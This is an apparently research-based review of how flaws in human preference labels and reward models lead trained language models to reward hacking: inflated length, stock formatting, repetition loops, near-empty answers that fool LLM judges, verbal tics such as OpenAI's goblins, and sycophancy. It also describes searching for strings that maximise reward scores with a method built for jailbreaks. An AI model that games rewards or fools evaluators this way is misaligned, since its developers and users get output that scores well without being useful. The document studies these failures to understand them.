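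Different runs on the same labels produced different favourite tokens, which suggests that the labels contained many candidates and that chance decided which one dominated. The slides illustrate this with a picture of a whack-a-mole game. Pang and colleagues suspected that blocking one token would make the policy switch to another, perhaps one harder to notice, but they did not test this.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this suspicion in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong recent reward model. In some runs they deducted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in the answer, to counter a preference for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the trained model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.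 Without the deduction, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the shift came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from one flaw in the reward to another. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause. Short answers leave less room for hedging or reasoning, so brevity alone could make them sound more confident and be wrong more often. In either case, fixing one problem created another that a check on length would have missed.

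### Text that the labels did not cover

The translation experiment most relevant to repetition had no mislabelled pattern. Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator against BLEURT, a reward model built from expert ratings of whole translations. Training raised the average BLEURT score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5, but problems appeared in translations of source passages with more than 180 tokens.

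The researchers measured repetition as the share of three-token sequences that had already appeared in the same translation. For example, "the cat sat the cat sat" contains four such sequences, and the last repeats the first, which gives 25%. The reference translations of these long passages averaged 12%. The policy's translations grew steadily more repetitive during training as their BLEURT score rose. One sentence in the paper, given as an example of about 40% repetition, starts with literary characters who were adopted or fostered and ends in a string of "and then" and "you know". Stronger KL penalties, within the range they tried, did not eliminate the problem.

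The expert ratings could hardly have trained BLEURT to reward repetition because, as described earlier, almost none of the rated translations were highly repetitive. Even fewer were long, with only about 25 exceeding 180 tokens.

It is less clear why repetition increased. BLEURT gave very repetitive and less repetitive long translations almost equal scores on average, which explains why training did not suppress repetition but not why it grew. Part of the growth may come from the translation model's tendency to loop as its next-token probabilities become more concentrated. Repetition may also have accompanied some other feature that BLEURT rewarded. Pang and colleagues describe the policy as exploiting the pattern, which is a stronger claim than these averages support.

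Their summarisation experiment produced the opposite kind of bad text. In the task, AgreeSum, the policy reads several articles and writes a summary faithful to all of them. The reward model, a classifier with 355 million parameters, predicted whether a summary was faithful to an article, with 79% accuracy on held-out examples. The shortest summary in the reward model's training data was seven tokens long. After reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer.

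Pang and colleagues treat the high scores for nearly empty summaries as another coverage gap, but this case differs from the repetitive translations. They concede that a nearly empty summary is technically faithful, since it makes almost no claims that the article could contradict. More labels of the same kind might therefore have confirmed the high scores, because the annotators had judged faithfulness and a useful summary must also be informative. Adding short summaries to the data would help only if the annotators had instructions to reject uninformative ones.

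### Length as a learned preference

Length is the best-studied case of a surface feature that passes from labels to reward model to policy. Wang and colleagues call the exploitation of writing style, and of length in particular, the most common form of reward hacking, which is the general term for raising a reward without doing what its designers wanted. The experiments that followed each link of the chain most closely come from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models and policies based on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on three sets of preferences:

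- WebGPT has human judgements of answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack has pairs of answers to technical questions, labelled by which got more upvotes.
- RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote one answer under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions to be unhelpful.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
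| Correlation between an answer's length and its reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The first two rows suggest that the reward models amplified a modest bias toward longer answers in the labels. In WebGPT, where this bias was smallest, always choosing the longer answer would agree with the human judges only 55.7% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same question, length and reward had a correlation of 0.72.

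For the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored hardly any better after training than before, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The figure for Stack may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

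To find out why such a small bias had such a large effect, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair through several rounds of reward-model training. For most pairs, the two answers kept nearly equal scores, which means the reward model never learned to tell them apart. It was confident mostly about pairs where it predicted that the longer answer was better, including many where that prediction was wrong. They conclude that a fairly small group of easy examples dominates what the reward model learns.

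They then rebalanced the labels and trained again, in one of the few interventions on real preference data. They discarded pairs until preferred answers were longer than rejected ones as often as they were shorter, and by similar amounts. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The change in the data also clearly changed the text. A policy trained against the new reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

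Balancing worked less well on the other two datasets. On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy still wrote longer answers than before training. This shows that balancing the number of longer and shorter winners does not guarantee a reward model that ignores length. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with length, because discarding pairs also leaves less data to learn from.

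A smaller test supports the same conclusion as the Stack result. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, it scored shorter answers slightly higher, and the policy trained on it did not become wordier. If reinforcement learning lengthened answers regardless of the reward, it should have lengthened these too. The policy's outputs did eventually start to "look strange", but Singhal and colleagues did not investigate further.

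The effect can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. It also produced longer answers on all three datasets.

Length is not a clear-cut annotation artifact, because longer answers often contain more information. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred this policy to the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model did much worse on both datasets, even though those answers were longer still, so training on length must have changed something besides length. The researchers suggest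 that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it added description instead. The judges were language models and may also have been biased toward longer answers.

These experiments cannot show whether the policies would have looped. When generating text for evaluation, Singhal and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable if they have already appeared. The penalty, a default in the software they used, would have hidden much of any repetition.

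Reward models can be biased towards short answers as well as long ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect answer. An older model favoured the long answers. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, favoured short answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Developers can still introduce a length bias through the training data, and their choice of data determines its direction.

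### Larger language models

The Sudoku policies had 43,000 parameters and no knowledge of language, while a small chatbot today has several billion parameters. A reward model built on a large language model has been trained on a great deal of normal text, so it might detect nonsense that no annotator ever labelled, which would make the Sudoku results a poor guide. Scale could also make things worse. Pang and colleagues point to earlier work on simulated tasks such as traffic control, where more capable agents were better at exploiting a flawed reward and ended up with worse true results. Experiments on small models cannot settle which effect is larger. A planted pattern is also much cleaner than anything likely to occur in practice, where a word appears in many contexts and tends to occur alongside several other features of good answers.

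*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to repeating the planted-error experiment on a larger model. The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. They started from preference pairs labelled by GPT-4, removed every answer containing bold text or lists, and added back a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting and in which the formatted answer won. They then tested each reward model on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting. An unbiased model would choose the formatted answer half the time.

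| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each column comes from separate reward models, with only one kind of formatting planted. The highest dose is at most about 500 pairs. As in the Sudoku experiment, the researchers had removed the natural counterexamples, so nothing in the data contradicted the planted pairs. Even so, the results show that what a large model has learned about language does not protect it from a rare pattern in the labels. Even the reward model with no planted pairs had a slight preference for bold text, which must have come from something other than examples of bold text in the preference data.

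Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against a reward model with both patterns planted. Before training, 0.4% of the policy's answers contained bold text and 27% contained lists. After PPO, 23% contained bold text and 47% contained lists. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new answers from the policy and scores them with the reward model raised these to 27% and 56%. After a single round of DPO on answers collected beforehand, only 4% contained bold text. This fits the idea that a policy exploits a flaw more when the reward model keeps scoring what the policy has just learned to write.

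The planted pairs probably did not cause all of this. Zhang and colleagues list two policies that other researchers had trained from the same starting model, using larger sets of ordinary preference data with nothing planted in them. One used bold text in 42% of its answers and the other in 8%, and both used lists in about half. Ordinary preferences can therefore spread formatting as widely as the planted ones did. A separate DPO experiment gives a better comparison because it includes a reward model trained without planted pairs. That reward model also increased the use of bold and lists, but the one trained with planted bold text increased bold further.

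None of these answers was degenerate. On a standard benchmark that corrects for length, the PPO policy's win rate rose from 10% to 29%, although its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76.9% to 73.6%. Even a strongly planted preference for formatting led this policy only to use a stock format, the mildest of the failures described earlier.

Other recent work suggests that naturally occurring patterns in the labels also carry over, at least to the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind several popular reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had preferred it only slightly, choosing it 54.4% of the time. Yet reward models trained on the full data tended to favour the answer with more jargon, and they disagreed with most human judges on more than half of the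 test pairs that differed mainly in jargon. Annotators had preferred answers with lists more strongly, choosing them 65.5% of the time, but the reward models favoured lists about as much as the human judges in the test did. A large imbalance in the labels can reflect what people really like, so its size does not show whether it is an artifact.

Overused words are also hard to trace to wrong labels. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that models use far more often after learning from human feedback, and showed that human evaluators prefer texts containing many of them. It is unclear from the study whether this preference comes from the evaluators' backgrounds or from the task of giving feedback. If readers slightly prefer each text that contains such a word, no single label is wrong, and the overuse becomes a problem only when the same words recur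 across many answers.

Models do not always adopt planted patterns, either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varied how often a misleading pattern accompanied the right answer and compared three training methods. DPO and a related method that also learns from preferences were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning, while plain imitation did better on tasks with long and complex contexts. The comparison shows that the outcome depends on the task and the training method, but neither preference method used a separate reward model, so it does not show how patterns in the labels pass through one.

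The experiments that show loops in current models did not trace them to labels. *Manifold Percolation* (2025) trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to write film reviews with positive sentiment. By step 300 of ordinary PPO, the policy's output had collapsed into text such as "Good good good", while its reward was higher than that of a more restrained version. This looks just like the result of the additive reward described earlier, but it can happen without any artifact in the sentiment labels. "Good" really is a positive word, and the reward measured sentiment rather than the readability the researchers also wanted.

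*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a milder case with Qwen3-4B. Training the model to write stories that score well against written criteria raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6. Some stories also contained stray symbols and foreign-language tokens mid-sentence. A modified method, which compared stories in pairs and changed the criteria as training progressed, reduced the repetition measure to 7.5. The rewards came from language-model judgements rather than human preference labels, so a judge that is insensitive to these faults can cause the same symptoms as flawed human labels.

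Training on human preferences can also remove loops. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) counted how often summarisers produced very long, repetitive outputs, typically of more than 2,500 tokens. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example summaries, these made up 3.9% of outputs on one dataset and 3.1% on another. In one such output, the model repeated citation markers until it reached the length limit. After reinforcement learning with a human-preference reward, the rates fell to 0.07% and zero. The count excludes shorter repetition, but it shows that loops can come from imitation and that training with a reward model that gives them low scores can remove them.

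## Tests that score reward models directly

A policy trained against a reward model may produce loops because the reward model overvalues them or because language models tend to loop anyway. To test the reward model alone, researchers can choose the text themselves and score it. This can reveal an inflated reward, but it can't show by itself where the error came from or whether a policy would ever write that text.

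### Scoring every one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the models came from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, and the tenth was the best one with two billion parameters. All ten are based on either Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, or Meta's Llama 3 family, which has about 128,000. The tokens include word fragments, code, emoji and pieces of many languages.

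The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, but their rankings differed. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and "felicity". It also scored "sonder" highly, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave them mostly to code fragments such as ".assertFalse".

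Both models also gave very low scores to some names of minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that these names appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that annotators rejected. That would be an annotation artifact that lowers a score instead of raising it. They did not check the preference data to confirm this.

### Agreement between models and with people

For a comparison with human judgements, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. The data cover more than 7,000 items and 1.8 million choices. The researchers asked each reward model for the greatest "thing, person, or concept" and scored every item as the answer. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

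$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average tau between two reward models was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order if ties are ignored. The average between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

The first figure sets a minimum on the models' errors. If two models disagree about 22% of pairs, at least one of them must be wrong about each of those pairs by any single standard, so their average error rate is at least 11%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics, first.

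The low agreement with people is harder to interpret because the site's visitors saw pictures, they were not a representative sample, and "which do you rank higher?" is a vague question. They ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. This gap may reflect a different reading of the question rather than a mistake.

### Frequency bias

Christian and colleagues also tested whether reward models score common English words higher than rare ones. They used three versions of the question, which asked for the best, the greatest and the worst thing ever. Positive words tend to be common in English, which alone could produce the pattern when the question asks for something good, so they repeated the analysis controlling for each word's sentiment. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, that scored more frequent words significantly higher.

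| Question | Without control | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment seems to explain most of the effect for "best". It explains none of the effect for "worst", which is the strongest evidence that reward models overvalue common words regardless of their sentiment. The drop for "best" may also be partly statistical, because the controlled analysis can use only words with a sentiment rating, and a smaller sample makes a real effect harder to detect. The counts do not measure how large the bias is.

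Christian and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the base model, the language model from which a developer builds the reward model. Base models learn to predict text, so they assign common words a high probability, and some of this tendency may carry over into the reward model's scores. The bias may also come from annotators. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that they systematically favour familiar text. If so, a reward model that does the same has learned correctly from its labels. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lends some support to the base-model explanation. It found that post-training, the stage that includes learning from human preferences, barely increases language-model judges' preference for predictable writing.

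### What reward models inherit from their base models

The 2025 data gave only weak evidence that reward models inherit their token rankings from their base models. Models with the same base ranked tokens more alike, but they also tended to have similar positions on RewardBench, and those positions explained most of the similarity.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, provides much better evidence. It scored the same ten models on 54 versions of the question, using a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words, such as "love" and "friends". For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For negative questions, the pattern reversed. The differences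 were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to the words, even before any instruction tuning. The preference data used for the reward models could not have caused this split, because the base models had never been trained on it.

Finally, they trained their own reward models from the two base models, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. With other amounts of data, closing the gap took about 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after that many pairs. Another developer's pair of reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs,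 though their training included a term designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so these experiments do not demonstrate an inflated reward. But they suggest that in a coverage gap, where the labels provide little information about a kind of text, the score depends partly on what the base model learned earlier and not just on chance. Reward models in an ensemble may therefore share errors if they have the same base.

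### Frequency bias and the repetition of rare tokens

A bias towards common words seems to conflict with the frequent remark that overoptimised policies repeat rare tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the example of a policy that does this because artifacts in reward-model training happen to raise those tokens' scores, but the book gives no data or citation for it.

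Both can be true, because frequency bias describes average scores, while optimising a policy favours the highest scores. Suppose a vocabulary has 5,000 common tokens whose scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and 100,000 rare tokens whose scores average −1, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The rare tokens' scores vary more because each token appears in few preference pairs, so the labels constrain its score less. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best common token should score about 3.7 and the best rare one about 5.6, even though rare tokens score lower on average.

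Real scores have some of these features. In all ten models that Christian and colleagues tested, the distribution leaned towards a few unusually high scores, though only slightly in one model. Obscure words can be among the highest, as "sonder" was. Their frequency analysis also covered only words in a published list of English word frequencies, so it can't rule out high scores for code fragments or pieces of words. But rarity does not generally help. The lowest scores in one model went mostly to code, and a policy that almost never writes a token is unlikely to learn to use it, even if it scores well. The "conduct" example from Pang and colleagues may be typical, in that the word was rare in the annotated text but easy for the policy to produce.

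A policy can also repeat a rare token without a separate reward model to exploit. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained language models directly on ranked answers, with a loss that depends only on the differences between the answers' probabilities. Of 17 base models, 14 collapsed, most of them into repeating one token. Llama-2-7B ended up repeating "textt", and 96% of its samples were degenerate, but it still picked the best of four held-out answers 99.5% of the time.

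Li and colleagues traced this to the internal vector from which a model computes its next token. Training shifted the vector in nearly the same direction for good and bad answers. This barely changed the difference between their scores, so the loss did little to stop the shift from growing. The model's output layer turned the shift into a bonus for particular tokens, and the largest bonuses often went to rare tokens because of how the model represents them. When the researchers added the learned shift to an untrained copy of the model, the copy also collapsed, but random shifts of the same size did not cause collapse.

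The collapse depended on a loss that keeps pushing good and bad answers apart long after the model can distinguish them. Standard DPO stops pushing much sooner and did not cause the collapse. Even so, a loop of a rare token does not by itself show that a reward model overvalued that token.

One of these runs also directly tests how a reward model scores degenerate text. After the policy was trained on a general-purpose dataset, 99% of its samples were repetitive or nearly empty. Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent public reward model, scored them above the starting model's samples on only 25% of prompts. Even that figure may overstate how well it scores repetitive text, because the starting model had no instruction tuning and some of its samples were probably poor.

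### Searching for longer strings

Scoring every possible answer soon becomes impossible as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues therefore adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers designed to find text that bypasses a chatbot's safety training. It starts from an arbitrary string of fixed length and uses the reward model's gradients, which indicate how the score would respond to small changes, to choose promising token swaps. It then scores the candidates, keeps an improvement and repeats.

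They ran the search on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-based model. For the "greatest thing" question, the best single token, "LOVE", had scored about 4.6. A three-token answer of the Markdown symbol for bold text, "LIFE" and a full stop scored 9.4. Much of this increase may have come from formatting and punctuation, which would fit the preference for bold text that Zhang and colleagues found in reward models.

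Many of the longer results were ungrammatical, and emoji were common. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" began "Ultimate answer & undervalued", ended "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. A high-scoring answer to the "worst thing" question included "This famous response WINS!" Careful judges would be unlikely to rate these strings highly, so their rewards may well be inflated. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) adapted a similar search to measure how extreme reward-model scores can get.

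Neither of the two published high-scoring answers to the "best thing" question is a repetitive loop. If this reward model added a bonus for each copy of a high-scoring token, "LOVE" repeated twenty times should score far above 9.7. Its scores therefore look closer to the saturating rule described earlier than to the additive one. This is weak evidence, because the search changes one string step by step and may miss higher-scoring ones.

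The search also finds text that a policy might never produce. If each of a string's 20 tokens has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing at its position, the whole string has a probability of one in 10<sup>60</sup>, far too low for sampling to find it. Reinforcement learning could reach it only through more probable strings that score better than ordinary answers. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy, and they say it is unclear how their findings interact with the base model and the KL penalty.

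Testing reward models on single tokens has another weakness. Preference pairs normally contain full answers, so a reward model has seen few labels for one-token answers, even to questions that ask for one word. Its scores on them may reflect how it extrapolates more than how it judges ordinary text. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whole answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon. The models' preferences still conflicted with the majority human preference in 39.4% of evaluations, so the errors also occur on ordinary answers.

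Such tests require researchers to guess which features matter. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a language model to propose explanations of a reward model's scores, using feedback from the reward model to make the explanations more accurate.

### Near-empty answers that model judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the flaw while training a policy to solve reasoning problems. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The reward came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model that compared each answer with a correct reference answer and replied yes or no, and it kept accepting these openers.

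Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on problems from five datasets. They paired the problems with ten near-empty answers, including a colon, a full stop and a blank space, all of which the judges should have rejected.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for any answer and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
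| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Ordinary accuracy again did not reveal the problem, since Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders on normal answers almost as closely as GPT-4o did. Larger judges were not always safer, as the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 12.6% of the near-empty answers. Asking the judges to reason before deciding helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped much more, reducing Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero.

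The result confirms that a policy can find a high-scoring, nearly meaningless answer during training. This one was easier to find than most of the strings from the gradient-guided search would be, because "Solution" is a natural way to begin an answer and the policy only had to stop early. The result does not show that labelling artifacts cause the problem, because these judges differ from the reward models in the rest of this account. They give a verdict in words and see a reference answer, and the five in the table are general-purpose models that their developers had not fine-tuned for reward modelling.

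The effect of further training suggests a gap in what the training data covered. After fine-tuning on 160,000 graded answers, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted 1.1% of the near-empty answers, down from 12.6%. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong to the training data, the rate fell to 0.1%, even though those sentences included none of the ten test answers.

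## Observations of models in production

Anyone can count the words that a commercial chatbot overuses, but usually only its developer can inspect the rewards that shaped it, and developers seldom publish what they find. In the best-documented case, which was harmless, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across both. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Large percentage rises can start from very low rates, and the company was not alarmed at the time.

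Mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Some of that gap can be explained without a flaw in the reward, because the personality's hidden instructions included "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

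To look for a further cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure does not measure how much higher they scored within each dataset, and the difference could have been large or tiny. A reward unaffected by the creature words would score those outputs higher in about half the datasets by chance. If there were 21 datasets, the smallest number that can give 76.2%, a share at least this high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

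The outputs probably differed in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is likely to be more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The audit therefore doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Training makes the word more common whether it raises the score itself or just tends to appear in answers that score higher for other reasons.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without them. For example, if the rate had tripled from 1% to 3% with the instructions, it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other.

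Training on the model's own writing could then entrench the tic. When answers containing the tic are rewarded, the model writes more of them during training. Developers use some of these answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them produces the tic more readily. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

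OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, which suggests that the habit no longer depended on the instructions that had first encouraged it. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about these and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

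The text remained coherent, and the repetition was a mild tic, far from a loop or gibberish. OpenAI does not say whether human labels lay behind the Nerdy reward. It could have come from a model trained on human preferences, or from a language model grading answers against a written description of the style. The case is good evidence that a reward can favour a word and that training can spread the word well beyond its original setting, but it provides no evidence that an annotation artifact started the process.

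### "Delve" and the preferences of human raters

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have looked for a link between human labels and the best-known words that models overuse. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no apparent scientific reason. GPT-3.5 also used them more than human authors did.

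Juzek and Ward considered explanations for GPT-3.5's overuse of certain words, ranging from the original training text to the sampling settings. Training text seemed an unlikely cause, because the words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and older research abstracts than in GPT-3.5's writing. Some commentators had suggested that the words came from the English of the people hired to give feedback, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign that any variety of English used them unusually often, though most of their samples held only about a million words each.

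They then compared two versions of Llama 2, one before and one after fine-tuning and RLHF. The earlier version was about equally uncertain when predicting human-written abstracts and GPT-3.5's rewrites of them (1.62 and 1.63 on their measure of entropy). The later version was clearly less uncertain about the rewrites (0.89) than about the originals (1.05). Human feedback could explain this, but so could fine-tuning, and the rewrites differed from the originals in much more than 21 words. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that opened with "delve".

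*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 half-finished abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

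The exact multiples mean little, because 0.6 per million in a corpus of 2.3 million words is one or two occurrences. "Radar" also rose 27-fold, but only because several abstracts were about radar and the tuned model, unlike the base model, stayed on the subject.

Juzek and Ward next tested whether people prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts matched for content and length, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire labellers in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the words. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a lead of only 0.1 points, compared with 2.94 for a token that wins 95% of its pairs.

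Even this small preference is uncertain. The study's main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Its regression accounts for differences between participants and between pairs, but the reported significance test compares the average with zero instead of 50%. The figures from that test imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% one and a half standard errors above 50%.

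The result for "nuanced" fits the theory poorly. The word had the largest rise of any, yet participants chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word may have stuck out to participants, as "delve" had. People who labelled data before such words became notorious might have reacted differently.

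Even if the comparison showed a firm preference, it could not show how a separate reward model would have scored these words, because Meta trained Llama 3 on human preferences with DPO.

### Early chatbots and later reports

The evidence about older chatbots is mostly anecdotal. Lambert lists recurring signs of overoptimisation in early models: stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", hedging, constant apologies, and endless repetition of "Javascript". Lambert describes them as biases in the preference data that training amplified. This explanation is plausible for the stock phrases and apologies, but no public record links any of these behaviours to particular labels. It is most doubtful for the "Javascript" repetition, since language models also loop without any reward training.

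A better-recorded episode shows that human votes can favour an exaggerated style. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from different models. Lambert recounts that the ranked model was a special version tuned for the site's voters, with long, emoji-filled and relentlessly enthusiastic answers. The version Meta released placed far lower when the site later ranked it. Also in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of a different reward failure, excessive agreement with users.

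In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research and user reports on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026. Users complained about forced cadence and repeated vocabulary in Grok 4.7 and recycled dialogue in a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but praised other new models for clearer prose. Most of the posts did not include full prompts and outputs. Wu and colleagues conclude that user reports cannot show what happened in training, and that there are few comparable measurements of the newest models.

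The review also covers a post-mortem from Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2.6-Pro model repeated tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. Xiaomi counted a repetition when one response contained the same call twice with identical inputs. Three days after launching the model in September 2026, Xiaomi replaced it with a version that repeated itself less. This count measures repeated actions and would not include repeated phrases in the model's prose.

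Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a case with a documented labelling error. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers to the same problem, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem, it repeatedly derived the correct area, 24, but then wrote 48. It produced many lines such as "I keep writing 48 by accident", and its final answer was 48.

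Anthropic often saw this on problems where the reward label was wrong. In this case, training had given a higher reward for the wrong answer, 48. Anthropic traced the model's "48" to an internal feature that promoted that number. The feature was already active while the model was processing the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

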